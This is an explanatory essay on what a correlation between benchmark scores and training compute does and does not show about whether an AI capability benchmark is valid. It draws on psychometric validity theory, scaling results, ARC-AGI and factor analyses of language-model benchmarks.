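# What a correlation with training compute shows about an AI capability score

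## Capability scores, training compute and the idea of validation

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Most readers treat a benchmark score as a capability score, meaning a measure of how much of some ability a model has, such as mathematical reasoning or planning. This interpretation also matters in law. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, notes that the European Union's AI Act sorts general-purpose models partly by capabilities assessed with "indicators and benchmarks". On most benchmarks, scores rise as developers use more computation in training, and some researchers treat that rise as a sign that a benchmark works.

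For example, *BANGLAPLAN* (October 2026) tests language models on problems in Bangla that require planning under constraints. In the Qwen3.5 family of models, the share of exactly correct answers rose from 3.3% with 2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to 30.9% with 27 billion, or about 7.4 percentage points for each doubling in size.

*BANGLAPLAN* lists this among its results. Other benchmark papers have used the same kind of rise to defend the test. *AraDynFact* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of factual knowledge in Arabic, argues that scores on a reliable benchmark should rise steadily with model size, and cites a steady rise across Qwen3 models as confirmation. The argument depends on the benchmark being sensitive enough "to capture differences in reasoning capacity", although it is meant to test factual knowledge. *100-LongBench* (2025), which tests how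 models handle long texts, counts higher scores for larger models as further verification of its data.

Larger models score higher on tests of Arabic facts and long documents, as well as on this test of planning. So even if larger models do plan better, their higher scores may be only weak evidence that the test measures planning in particular.

### A score and what it stands for

A score of 30.9% describes one model's answers to one set of problems. It is meant to measure planning ability, which is a construct, meaning a property that nobody can observe directly. A score can easily reflect things other than planning. In *BANGLAPLAN*, 25.6% of the problems have no solution, so a program that always answered "infeasible" would get about a quarter of the problems right without planning anything, and would score far higher than the smallest Qwen3.5 model. Another model, Gemma 3 12B, scored 8.5%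 with a format error rate of 70.3%, so its score is very weak evidence about its planning ability either way. Better planning doesn't explain all of the rise within the Qwen3.5 family either, since the headline score rose by 7.4 points per doubling while accuracy on the plans themselves rose by only 4.1.

Validating a score means gathering evidence for a particular interpretation of it. The idea comes from psychology, where *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) asked what justifies saying that a test measures something like anxiety. Cronbach and Meehl imagined a test X that correlates .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. That correlation shows how well X predicts sweating, but it doesn't establish that X measures proneness to anxiety, because X might measure academic ambition instead. They then supposed that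 X also correlates .45 with friends' ratings of tenseness and .68 with an existing anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or vocational aim, which a test of ambition should track. Together, these results support the anxiety interpretation in a way that the sweating correlation alone did not. Even then, they wrote, a construct is "at best adopted, never demonstrated to be 'correct'".

Three kinds of evidence in that example recur throughout the literature on AI benchmarks.

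*Criterion evidence* supports a score by showing that it is related to a variable outside the test. An employer with no interest in block sorting itself may still use a block-sorting test because it predicts who does the job well. For a planning benchmark, a natural criterion would be how often each model's schedules work when a firm uses them. Training compute is also a variable outside the test, so a correlation with it has the form of criterion evidence, but the purpose of a planning test is not to find out how much compute went into a model.

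*Convergent evidence* is a high correlation between different measures of the same construct. Models that do well on one planning benchmark should also do well on others, including those with quite different problems and scoring. This evidence is hard to get in practice. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) observe in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* that few if any AI benchmarks have been checked this way, so there is no trusted benchmark to compare a new one with.

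*Discriminant evidence* is a finding that a score behaves differently from measures of other constructs, where theory predicts it should. Kearns argues that if scores on one mathematics benchmark correlate no better with another mathematics benchmark than with geography trivia, the data provide no evidence of a mathematical ability separate from a general ability to do well on benchmarks. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) combines the convergent and discriminant requirements by saying that results should correlate "with, and only with, tests for similar phenomena".

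The condition "where theory says it should" matters, but it is hard to apply to planning. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, proposes starting from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a widely used account of human abilities. In that theory, planning problems are one narrow kind of reasoning task, and all the broad abilities correlate with one another to some degree. A planning score should therefore correlate with other reasoning scores, and the useful test is whether it correlates more strongly with them than with, say, factual recall scores. Freiesleben concedes that a theory of human minds may not carry over to language models, but without some theory of this kind we can't tell which correlations are too high.

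The word "planning" also refers to more than one construct. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) finds two distinct abilities, operational ability and structural enumeration, within a single planning benchmark, and reports that larger models improve mainly in operational ability. *Can AI Reason Like an Urban Planner?* (2026) uses "planning" to mean urban planning.

### Training compute

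Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Researchers usually give it in FLOP, short for floating-point operations. Few developers publish the figure, but for an ordinary language model anyone who knows two other numbers can estimate it:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or piece of a word. *Estimation*, a methods page from Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a large database of models, explains where the six comes from. Running one token forward through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many, or four, which brings the total to six.

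How To Scale Your Model's *Training LLaMA 3 on TPUs* calculates the training compute for Meta's Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters. Each token takes 6 × 70 billion, or 4.2 × 10^11, operations, and Meta trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so the total is 4.2 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. For the largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens, the same shortcut gives 3.79 × 10^25 FLOP, close to the 3.8 × 10^25 that *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports.

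Many benchmark papers plot scores against parameter count instead, because developers of open models publish it. Parameter count is only a rough substitute for training compute, because models of the same size can be trained on different amounts of data. Meta trained Llama 2 on 1.8 trillion tokens, so the 70-billion-parameter version took about 7.6 × 10^23 FLOP, an eighth of the compute for the Llama 3 model of the same size. Parameter count is an even rougher substitute for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for any given token, because only the active parameters count towards compute.

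Researchers nearly always compare compute on a logarithmic scale, where each step multiplies the quantity by a fixed amount. Models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, each trained on about 15 trillion tokens, take roughly 7 × 10^23, 6 × 10^24 and 4 × 10^25 FLOP. On an ordinary axis starting at zero, the smallest would sit 2% of the way to the largest and the middle one 17%, so any line fitted to the three would depend mostly on the largest. On a log axis they are almost evenly spaced. The log scale also fits how scores tend to behave. In a formula that Kearns takes from earlier work on benchmark scaling, each tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount to the log-odds of a correct answer. This produces an S-shaped curve that rises slowly near the bottom, steepens in the middle and flattens as the score nears 100%.

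For closed models the compute figure is much less certain. When a developer does not disclose parameters and tokens, Epoch AI multiplies the number of chips, the training time, the chips' top speed and the fraction of that speed the run achieved, typically 30–50%. The error grows if some of those inputs are also guesses. Epoch AI grades its entries by 90% ranges, from a factor of three either way ("confident") through ten ("likely") to 31 ("speculative"). GPT-4 is in the speculative group because its estimate rests on second-hand reports. A factor of 31 either way covers about three orders of magnitude, more than the gap between the 8- and 405-billion-parameter models above. Other estimates are inferred from benchmark scores, based on how much compute a model with such results probably needed. Epoch AI warns against using these to study how benchmarks relate to compute, because they already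 assume a relation between the two.

Training compute also excludes the computation a model uses when it answers. Many current models can generate a long chain of working before they reply. On *BANGLAPLAN*, turning this on for the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 raised its score from 30.9% to 80.3% without changing its weights, a bigger gain than going from 2 to 27 billion parameters. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, on unfamiliar puzzle games and with one set of test software, the model's score ranged from 17.5% at low reasoning effort to 62.7% at maximum. It scored 35.2% with no reasoning at all, so its score did not rise steadily with effort. A chart of scores against training compute would put all of a model's results at the same point on the horizontal axis.

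### Correlation across a model panel

A compute correlation is the correlation between a score and training compute across a set of models, called the model panel. The panel plays the same role as the group of people in a psychological study, and its make-up matters. Desai and colleagues used 53 models from 31 families, with open models ranging from 0.5 to 685 billion parameters. The urban planning study used 25 models, but 12 were variants of Qwen, so it had far fewer than 25 independent cases. Kearns doubts that language models form a "population" in the usual statistical sense, partly because companies may release only the models that did well in internal tests.

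The usual measure is Pearson's correlation, r, which runs from −1 to 1 and shows how close the points lie to a straight line. Its square is the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line relationship with the other accounts for. Spearman's correlation applies the same calculation to ranks, so it depends only on how similarly the two measures order the models.

Suppose five invented models have training compute of 10^22, 10^23, 10^24, 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP and score 10, 12, 20, 60 and 90% respectively. Pearson's r is 0.87 against raw compute and 0.93 against the logarithm of compute, because the points then lie closer to a straight line. Spearman's correlation is 1 in both cases, since more compute always goes with a higher score and taking logarithms does not change the order. If the second and third models swapped scores, Spearman's correlation would drop to 0.9.

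Two scores that both follow training compute will correlate with each other for that reason alone. A partial correlation is the correlation that remains between them after removing from each score the part that compute predicts.

When there are many benchmarks, the correlations between pairs become too numerous to read one by one, so researchers use principal components. Suppose a set of models is tested on three benchmarks, in planning, mathematics and coding, and the scores on each are rescaled to a variance of 1, for a total variance of 3. The first principal component is the weighted sum of the three scores that varies most across the models, with weights whose squares add up to 1. If every pair of benchmarks correlates at 0.8, the three weights are equal, at 0.58, and the component has a variance of 2.6, or 87% of the total. If mathematics and coding still correlate at 0.8 but planning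 is uncorrelated with both, planning gets a weight of zero and the component's share falls to 60%. The lowest possible share with three benchmarks is 33%, which occurs when all three are uncorrelated.

Researchers often use the first principal component of benchmark scores to estimate a general factor, a single variable behind much of the shared variation in the scores. Because the calculation uses only the scores, it cannot show whether that shared variation comes from an ability, the scale of the models, or a way of handling multiple-choice questions.

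### Three claims that sound alike

Three claims are easy to confuse: that a score rises with compute, that compute predicts the score closely, and that the score measures the capability it is named after.

A capability score can rise clearly with training compute even when compute predicts it poorly. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) tested 41 open models on judging whether a character holds a mistaken belief. Accuracy rose by about 8 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters. Yet parameters, training tokens and instruction tuning (further training to follow requests) together accounted for only 44% of the variation between models, and the best model was about half the size of the largest. The logarithm of compute is, up to a constant, the logarithm of parameters plus the logarithm of tokens, so a straight line on log compute alone could not have explained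 more than 44% of the variation in that panel.

A benchmark score can be predicted closely only if models fall near the fitted line, and benchmarks differ widely in how much models scatter around it. Parameter count correlates with the urban planning score at r = 0.547, so it accounts for 30% of the variation in that score. *JFinBench* (2026) reports r = 0.82, or 67% of the variation, on a Japanese financial exam benchmark. That correlation is based on only nine models, though, and its standard 95% interval runs from about 0.34 to 0.96. One of the nine also scored higher than three others with about twice as many parameters.

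Whether a score measures planning, finance or an understanding of beliefs is a separate question, and the lack of a rise with training compute does not settle it. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026) tested four older open models on Blocksworld, a classic puzzle about stacking blocks. The largest, with 72 billion parameters, did worse than two much smaller ones. It came first on a version with the names changed, scoring 35% against 27.5% for a model an eighth of its size. Each test had 40 problems, so that lead was 14 solved against 11. The paper leaves the pattern as an open question, and these results are weak grounds for concluding that Blocksworld requires no planning.

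A very high correlation with training compute can also be a reason to doubt a capability score. Children get better at reasoning as they grow, so designers of early intelligence tests chose questions that older children answered correctly more often. Cronbach and Meehl accepted that practice but added that an item correlating .95 with age among elementary school pupils "would surely be suspect". A planning score that followed training compute that closely would be hard to distinguish from a measure of compute, just as such an item is hard to distinguish from a measure of age.

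## What a rise with training compute shows about a score

The papers that defend a test of Arabic facts or long documents by pointing to higher scores for larger models leave most of their argument unstated. In full it runs:

1. More training compute makes models more capable.
2. A valid capability score should therefore rise with training compute.
3. This score rises with training compute.
4. So this score is valid.

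Premise 1 has good support, though mostly as a claim about capability in general. Kearns recounts that the first scaling laws for language models described how well a model predicts unseen text from the same source as its training text. Those predictions improve smoothly as developers increase parameters, data and compute in the right proportions. Internet text contains political argument, mathematical working and historical facts, so a model that predicts it better tends to improve at many tasks at once. But this also gives us reason to expect scores on almost any test of language models to rise with training compute.

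Premise 2 holds only if the particular ability grows across the models in the panel. The ability may not grow if all the models are too weak to plan at all, or if they all already plan perfectly.

Premise 3 is hard to check with small tests. *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) scored models at a series of training budgets, from 6 × 10^18 FLOP upwards, on eleven benchmarks. Scores rose on COPA, a test of everyday cause and effect. But COPA has only 100 questions, so the standard error of a single score was 4.8 percentage points, and chance alone could easily move a model's score by five points.

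Even if all three premises hold, step 4 does not follow, because premise 2 is only about valid scores. If someone relabelled *100-LongBench* a planning benchmark without changing any of its questions, larger models would still outscore smaller ones by the same amount, and by the same argument we would conclude that it tests planning.

A score can also rise because models learn the answer format. Hugging Face's *Scaling FineWeb to 1000+ languages* describes tests of open models in nine languages. Models that specialise in one language, such as Typhoon-v1.5-8B for Thai, tended to do very well when they had to write out an answer, but often scored close to chance on multiple-choice questions about reasoning and general knowledge. One explanation Hugging Face offers is that these models hadn't trained for long enough to understand questions with lettered options. If that is right, part of the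 rise on a multiple-choice knowledge test comes from models learning to handle the format.

### How much a rise should change one's mind

Evidence for a claim is strong when it turns up much more often if the claim is true than if it is false. For a rising score, the likelihood ratio is the share of valid scores that rise divided by the share of invalid scores that rise. Multiplying the prior odds that a score is valid by this ratio gives the odds that it is valid after seeing it rise.

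Nobody knows the two shares, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 100 benchmarks are valid and 100 are invalid, and scores rise with training compute on 95% of the valid ones and 85% of the invalid ones. Scores then rise on 180 benchmarks, 95 of which are valid. Learning that a benchmark's scores rise therefore moves the probability that it is valid from 50% to about 53%. The likelihood ratio is 95/85, or about 1.12.

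One more demanding test is whether a planning score correlates more strongly with other planning scores than with trivia scores. If 60% of valid benchmarks and 15% of invalid ones pass, then 75 of the 200 benchmarks pass, 60 of them valid, and the probability that a benchmark is valid rises from 50% to 80%. Valid benchmarks fail this test far more often than they fail to rise with training compute, but passing it is much better evidence of validity because few invalid benchmarks pass.

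Finding the same rise in more model families adds little evidence, because the rises aren't independent. A score that rises among Qwen models because the larger ones follow instructions more carefully will probably rise among Gemma and Llama models for the same reason. Each further family therefore adds less, and the tenth adds almost nothing. If rises in ten families were independent, each with a ratio of 1.12, they would multiply the odds by about three and take the probability to 75%.

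### How many benchmarks rise

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) sorted all 210 tasks in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks from many research groups, by how scores changed with the scale of the model. Adding up its lists gives these totals:

| Pattern | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Smooth rise | 58 |
| Near chance up to some scale, then a clear rise | 67 |
| No model better than chance | 45 |
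| Better than chance, but unrelated to scale | 27 |
| Worse with scale | 5 |
| Too few examples, incomplete results or other | 8 |

Scores rose on 125 of the 210 tasks, or 60%. Excluding the 45 tasks on which every model was at chance and the 8 in the last row, the share is 125 of 157, or 80%. The tasks were sorted by hand, and the cutoff for "near chance" is partly a judgement call. Still, the tasks with smoothly rising scores include simple arithmetic, Hindi question answering, subject–verb agreement, tracking chess positions and predicting emotions from emojis. It is hard to think of one narrow ability that all of these measure.

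These shares limit how much a rise can show. If a share B of all benchmarks rise with training compute, learning that a particular one does can multiply the probability that it is valid by at most 1/B, and only if every valid benchmark rises. A starting probability of 50% can therefore increase to at most 83% when B is 60%, and to about 63% when B is 80%. The 63% limit is probably closer to the truth for benchmarks that current models can do at all, because some of the 45 flat tasks were too hard for models at the time. The largest model in the study was trained with 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half of what Meta later used for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.

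Far fewer tasks follow scale closely. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined results on 46 tasks and found that only 18, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites this figure as the share of tasks that "scale reliably". To count as predictable, a task's scores had to lie close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the model's loss, meaning its error in predicting text. The share of tasks that rise at all must be higher than 39%, because some of the other 28 rose along an S-shaped curve and others improved noisily. The study also plotted scores against loss rather than compute. Loss usually falls as compute grows, but it also depends on the training text and on the text used to measure it.

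Lourie and colleagues also found that scores on the same task can rise with scale in one study and not in another. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, scores for one set of models went up and down with scale, while scores for another set followed a smooth curve, even though both sets had trained on the same collection of web text. The studies differed in model design, prompts and the number of answer options. Scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, seemed to show no trend in one study because the models tested covered too narrow a range of losses.

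*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) takes the opposite view and proposes a formula that predicts benchmark accuracy directly from training FLOP. The disagreement is mainly about how closely scores follow scale, and averaging may explain some of it. The 46 tasks came from *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024), which fitted its law to average performance and left predicting individual tasks to later work. Irregularities in different tasks can cancel out, so an average can follow scale closely even when most of the tasks in it do not.

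Clear declines are uncommon. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) cites a count of 12 BIG-Bench tasks, out of 204, on which performance fell with scale, and finds the same pattern in 7.7% of the individual benchmark problems it studied.

### An input used as a criterion

A criterion is normally something that the ability should affect. In Freiesleben's example, someone chooses a language model to fill in tax forms based on its reasoning score, and the model's reasoning ability should affect the forms it later completes.

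Training compute comes before a model's abilities, which result from the training, whereas tax-form accuracy comes after them. A correlation with compute shows that the score reflects some effect of training, while a correlation with tax-form accuracy shows that it helps predict something people care about. Training has many effects, from a larger vocabulary to better recall of facts.

A close precedent in psychology is the expectation, mentioned earlier, that scores on an intelligence test should rise with a child's age. Anne Anastasi's textbook *Psychological Testing* discusses this check, called age differentiation, as a way to validate such tests. It can expose a bad test, such as a supposed measure of children's reasoning on which ten-year-olds do no better than six-year-olds. But passing the check doesn't show that a test measures reasoning, because shoe size and knowledge of song lyrics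 also rise with age. The check also makes sense only for traits that grow in childhood. If six-year-olds and ten-year-olds had the same average on a measure of shyness, that would not be a reason to reject it.

Psychologists can compare children of the same age, which removes age as an explanation. Doing the same for training compute is harder, because there are far fewer language models than children, and models with similar training compute often differ in many other ways.

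Paul Meehl, who wrote the 1955 validity paper with Cronbach, later used the phrase "crud factor" for the tendency of everything in psychology to correlate with everything else to some degree. When this is true, a researcher who predicts that two traits are related will often be right even if the theory behind the prediction is wrong. Among language models, shared dependence on compute is an obvious source of such correlations. A planning benchmark's compute correlation of 0.6 should therefore be compared with the correlations for other tests given to the same models, rather than with zero, because a spelling test or a trivia quiz might also correlate with compute at 0.6.

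### What a rise can rule out

The invented 85% above combined every way in which a score can be invalid, but a rise is strong evidence against some of them. Suppose a score is either valid or pure noise, and that 95% of valid scores rise while 5% of pure-noise scores seem to rise by luck. Seeing a rise then increases the probability that the score is valid from 50% to 95%. So a rise is good evidence that a score measures something training improves, but it does little to show what that is.

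Benchmark builders are right to worry about noise. In 2024, Hugging Face needed tests in nine languages that could show, early in training, which of several training datasets was best. It set up 185 existing tasks and trained 49 models, each with 1.5 billion parameters, on 30 billion tokens, scoring them at regular intervals. It kept 96 of the tasks and named them FineTasks.

A task qualified only if its score rose during training, which meant that the Spearman correlation between training step and score averaged at least 0.5 across runs. Hugging Face also looked for scores above chance, little variation between runs that differed only in random seed, and a stable ranking of models from one checkpoint to the next.

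This is effectively a correlation with compute within a training run. The number of parameters is fixed, so compute grows in proportion to the number of steps, reaching about 2.7 × 10^20 FLOP by the end. Spearman's correlation is therefore the same for steps and for compute. The threshold of 0.5 isn't high, but it filters out noise. With about 30 checkpoints, a score that varied at random from one checkpoint to the next would nearly always have a correlation between −0.4 and 0.4 in a single run, and the average over several runs would be even closer to zero.

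These checks caught real problems. XNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, met the criteria in six languages but failed in Chinese. The team tried four Chinese implementations before one worked. Native speakers had written that one, while the others were machine translations.

Checking for a rise is less likely to catch a scorer that is only partly broken. Lourie and colleagues left out SIQA, a test of social understanding, because a widely used evaluation package had shipped it with incorrect answers. Suppose a four-option test marks the wrong answer as correct on a fifth of its questions. A model that guesses will still score 25%, and one that really answers 90% of the questions correctly will score about 73%, so the scores rise clearly even though they are wrong.

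Hugging Face did not treat a rise as proof that a task measured the ability it was named for. It noted that many harder tasks, such as mathematics, stay at chance for a long time but are still useful, though not for comparing models early in training. *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap* dropped three of its eleven benchmarks for a similarly practical reason and kept the eight that rose by well more than their standard error. It dropped COPA because COPA would have contributed about two-thirds of the variance in an average of nine benchmarks.

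If a benchmark is selected because its scores rise with training compute, the rise should not be counted again as evidence that the benchmark is valid. People also select for this rise when they write benchmarks. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) observes that MMLU, a widely used test covering 57 subjects, focuses on tasks "expected to improve with scale". The more benchmark builders select this way, the closer the share of published benchmarks with rising scores gets to 100%, and the less any one rise can show about validity.

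### When a score stays flat

With the invented shares of 95% and 85%, a flat score is stronger evidence about validity than a rising one. Five valid benchmarks and 15 invalid ones stay flat, so a flat score lowers the probability of validity from 50% to 25%. This result depends heavily on assuming that nearly all valid scores rise. If 20% of valid scores stayed flat instead of 5%, a flat score would raise the probability slightly, to 57%.

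One common reason for a flat line is a floor effect, where a test is too hard for every model in the panel. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* gives an example from MMLU. The 7-billion-parameter versions of two older model families, Chinchilla and Gopher, took roughly 10^22 FLOP to train and scored around 25%, which is chance, in all four subject areas. The largest versions took about 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP and did much better. Anyone who had tested only the smaller models would have seen no rise.

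Very easy questions can have the same effect. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) grouped questions by difficulty and found that, on two benchmarks, the hardest and easiest groups stayed flat while most others improved steadily. On MMLU and two other tests, some groups followed a U-shaped curve and others an upside-down U. Curves like these can partly cancel out when averaged, making the overall score look flat.

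Prompts also affect scores. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* found that larger models failed some problems because they overthought them. Its experiments with different prompts suggest that the models could solve these problems but that the original prompts led them to wrong answers.

Other scores stay flat because they measure a propensity, which is what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. There is no general reason for a model's tendency to stereotype people to shrink or grow as compute increases. In the BIG-Bench lists, TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, shows no correlation with scale, and at least three of the five tasks that got worse test for social bias. Scores rose smoothly on one version of one of these bias tests and got worse on another.

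A flat line can also mean that a test measures a distinct ability that more of the usual training does not provide. The best-known case is ARC-AGI, which is meant to measure fluid intelligence, the ability to deal with unfamiliar problems. Each task in its first version shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker has to work out the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, states in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that the first version "resisted pretraining scaling". Pretraining is the initial stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. The foundation's explanation is that models with only this training can recall and blend patterns they have seen, but can't adapt to a new task as they work on it.

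The early scores fit that description. ARC was one of the 45 BIG-Bench tasks on which no model beat chance. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o reached 5% in 2024. Language models were also well behind a much simpler method. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the private test tasks by brute-force search through combinations of hand-written operations.

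Scores then rose sharply. In December 2024 a preview of OpenAI's o3, which works through a long chain of reasoning before it answers, scored 75.7%. It reached 87.5% with 172 times as much computation at answer time. Claude Opus 4.6, released in 2026, scored 93%. The benchmark was not broken, and language models could do well on it, even though the line had been flat.

It is harder to say whether the flat line reflected a distinct ability. ARC Prize thought so, writing that "You couldn't throw more compute at GPT-4 and get these results." That was a judgement, since nobody had tried it. A move from 0% to 5% could also be the slow start of an ordinary S-shaped curve. Suppose each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the odds of a correct answer by four. A model that starts at 1% then goes to 4%, 14%, 39% and 72%, and the first step or two could easily be mistaken for no progress.

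The o3 result can't settle the question, because several things changed at once. OpenAI had trained the tested model on 75% of the benchmark's public training tasks, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training. *ARC-AGI-3* provides better evidence. It reports that the newest models without reasoning at answer time still did poorly on the benchmark's first version in March 2026. If so, scaling pretraining further had not been enough for a good score, which makes a gradual S-curve a less likely explanation.

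Small models have also done surprisingly well with other methods. ARC Prize (2025) lists a winning competition score of 24.03% on the harder second version of the test, by a team from NVIDIA. The team used a model with only 4 billion parameters, trained it on artificial examples, and trained it further during the test.

The later rise needs as much scrutiny as the flat line. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that leading models have probably trained on so many ARC-like tasks that they no longer need to adapt much to new ones. Its evidence is that Gemini 3 Deep Think used the benchmark's number-to-colour mapping even though the prompt mentioned neither the mapping nor ARC-AGI. A score of 93% could therefore reflect better fluid intelligence, extensive practice on similar puzzles, or both.

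The third version replaced the grids with unfamiliar games to reduce this problem, and in March 2026 the best models scored below 1%. Later that year GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, and 35.2% with reasoning switched off. The lower score counts somewhat against the view that these puzzles require reasoning at answer time, although a model with reasoning switched off can still learn something from the result of each move.

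## One factor behind many capability benchmarks

If scores on most benchmarks rise with training compute, models that do well on one benchmark should tend to do well on others. Since 2023, researchers have tested this by collecting many models' scores on many benchmarks and calculating the correlation between each pair of benchmarks. The correlations are nearly always positive, and often high enough for a single general factor to account for most of the variation in scores between models.

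Psychologists have known about the same pattern in people for over a century. People with better verbal skills also tend to have better memories and spatial skills, and a general factor typically accounts for 40–50% of the variation in scores on a set of cognitive tests. The share is usually higher for language models.

### The first studies

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed published results for 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, a large collection of tests for language models. The average correlation between two tasks was 0.56. They used factor analysis, a method for finding a few unobserved variables, called factors, that could account for the correlations. It resembles principal components, but it sets aside the part of each score specific to one task. Each task has a loading on each factor, which measures how closely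 the two are related.

They chose three factors, using a rule that balances fit against simplicity. They labelled the factors comprehension, language modelling and reasoning, which accounted for 33%, 31% and 17% of the variation respectively. The correlations between the factors ranged from 0.22 to 0.51.

The evidence for this structure is shaky. The factor model's main fit index was 0.70, and researchers usually want at least 0.95. OpenAI and Cohere made 17 of the 29 language models, many of them different sizes of the same system. A second, Bayesian analysis gave three similar factors, but it used the same 29 models. The language modelling factor may also partly reflect how the tasks are scored. Three of its four tasks measure how well a model predicts running text, while most of the other tasks score the model's answers. Instruction tuning correlated at −0.50 with this factor and at 0.44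 with the reasoning factor. Tuned models may write less like the test texts without being worse at language.

A larger study, *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024), found a general factor instead. It started with 3,862 models from a public Hugging Face collection and kept 591 after removing near-duplicates. The average correlation between the 12 tests was 0.73, compared with 0.45–0.50 for typical human tests. The general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variation, and a narrower factor covered knowledge and reading.

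Ilić and Gignac expected four narrower abilities, but a model with those four did not work. They then tried parallel analysis, which keeps a factor only if it accounts for more variation than random data of the same size would produce. That left one factor, but models with one and two factors both fitted badly. They got an acceptable fit only after looking at the data and adding three extra links between pairs of similar tests. The evidence for a strong general factor is therefore much better than the evidence for any particular set of narrower abilities beneath it.

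The choice of tests probably made the general factor look stronger. Nine of the 12 came from MMLU, so they shared a multiple-choice format. The correlations also followed subject matter less closely than one might expect. Two of the tests used questions from the same elementary mathematics set, yet their correlation was only 0.35, the lowest in the study. A test of law, business ethics and philosophy correlated at 0.99 with one that included marketing and computer security.

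Parameter count correlated with the general factor at 0.54, so a straight line accounts for 29% of the factor's variation. A curve accounts for about six percentage points more. The factor rose steeply up to about 10 billion parameters, levelled off between 10 and 20 billion, and climbed slowly from 30 to 80 billion. Most of the variation remains unexplained, which is not surprising because parameter count is a rough substitute for training compute.

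### Newer and larger comparisons

Epoch AI publishes rank correlations between pairs of benchmarks in its database. In its summary, the median is 0.73 overall, 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories, which Epoch AI describes as "nearly as high". Its description of the method swaps the 0.79 and 0.68 and gives the number of benchmarks as 15 instead of 17.

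If benchmarks mainly measured the subjects in their names, the gap would probably be larger than 0.11. But the individual correlations are rough, because Epoch AI accepts any pair of benchmarks with at least five models in common. With only five models, two unrelated benchmarks would reach a rank correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time by chance.

The range of models tested also affects how closely benchmarks agree. Epoch AI notes that one of its measures covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Almost any test would rank those two the same way. Another benchmark covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings could more easily differ from those of other tests.

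In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) ran a factor analysis on 156 models' scores on ten widely used benchmarks. Parallel analysis again pointed to one factor, which accounted for 75% of the variation. Every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on this factor, so it accounts for more than half of the variation in each one.

They therefore built something different, adapting three tests that psychologists use to assess reasoning, working memory and mental flexibility. Yet the models' average scores on these tests correlated at 0.86 with their average scores on 11 standard benchmarks. With only ten models, the standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.50 to 0.97, so it is hard to say how much the new tests add.

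### Measuring the overlap

Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, express the overlap between benchmarks as a single number, which they call effective dimensionality. They calculate it in three steps:

1. Put the scores in a table with one row per benchmark and one column per model, and subtract each row's average. Only the differences between models remain.
2. Find the principal components and the variance of the scores along each one.
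3. Add up the variances and square the total. Then divide by the sum of the squared variances.

Suppose two benchmarks each have a variance of 1 and correlate at 0.8. The first component has a variance of 1.8 and the second 0.2. These variances add up to 2, and 2 squared is 4. Their squares are 3.24 and 0.04, which add up to 3.28. The effective dimensionality is therefore 4/3.28, or about 1.22.

For two benchmarks with equal variance and a correlation of r, the calculation simplifies to 2/(1 + r²). The result is 2 when the benchmarks are uncorrelated, 1.6 when they correlate at 0.5, and 1 when they correlate perfectly.

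Effective dimensionality can be low even when benchmarks are uncorrelated, because the definition does not rescale the scores. Two uncorrelated benchmarks with variances of 9 and 1 have an effective dimensionality of 10²/(81 + 1), which is also 1.22.

Sha and Zhao applied the measure to version 2 of the Open LLM Leaderboard, where Hugging Face scored 4,576 models on six benchmarks. The benchmarks cover instruction following, mathematics, graduate-level science, broad knowledge and two kinds of reasoning. The effective dimensionality was 1.66 out of a possible 6, and the first principal component accounted for 75.6% of the variation.

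Two of the six benchmarks, BBH and MMLU-Pro, ranked the models almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.96, even though BBH is a set of difficult reasoning tasks and MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU. The correlation stayed between 0.88 and 0.97 in seven smaller groups of models, including groups of similarly sized models, so the agreement does not come only from comparing very small models with very large ones. Removing MMLU-Pro changed the effective dimensionality by less than 0.02, while removing IFEval, which tests instruction following, changed it by 0.30.

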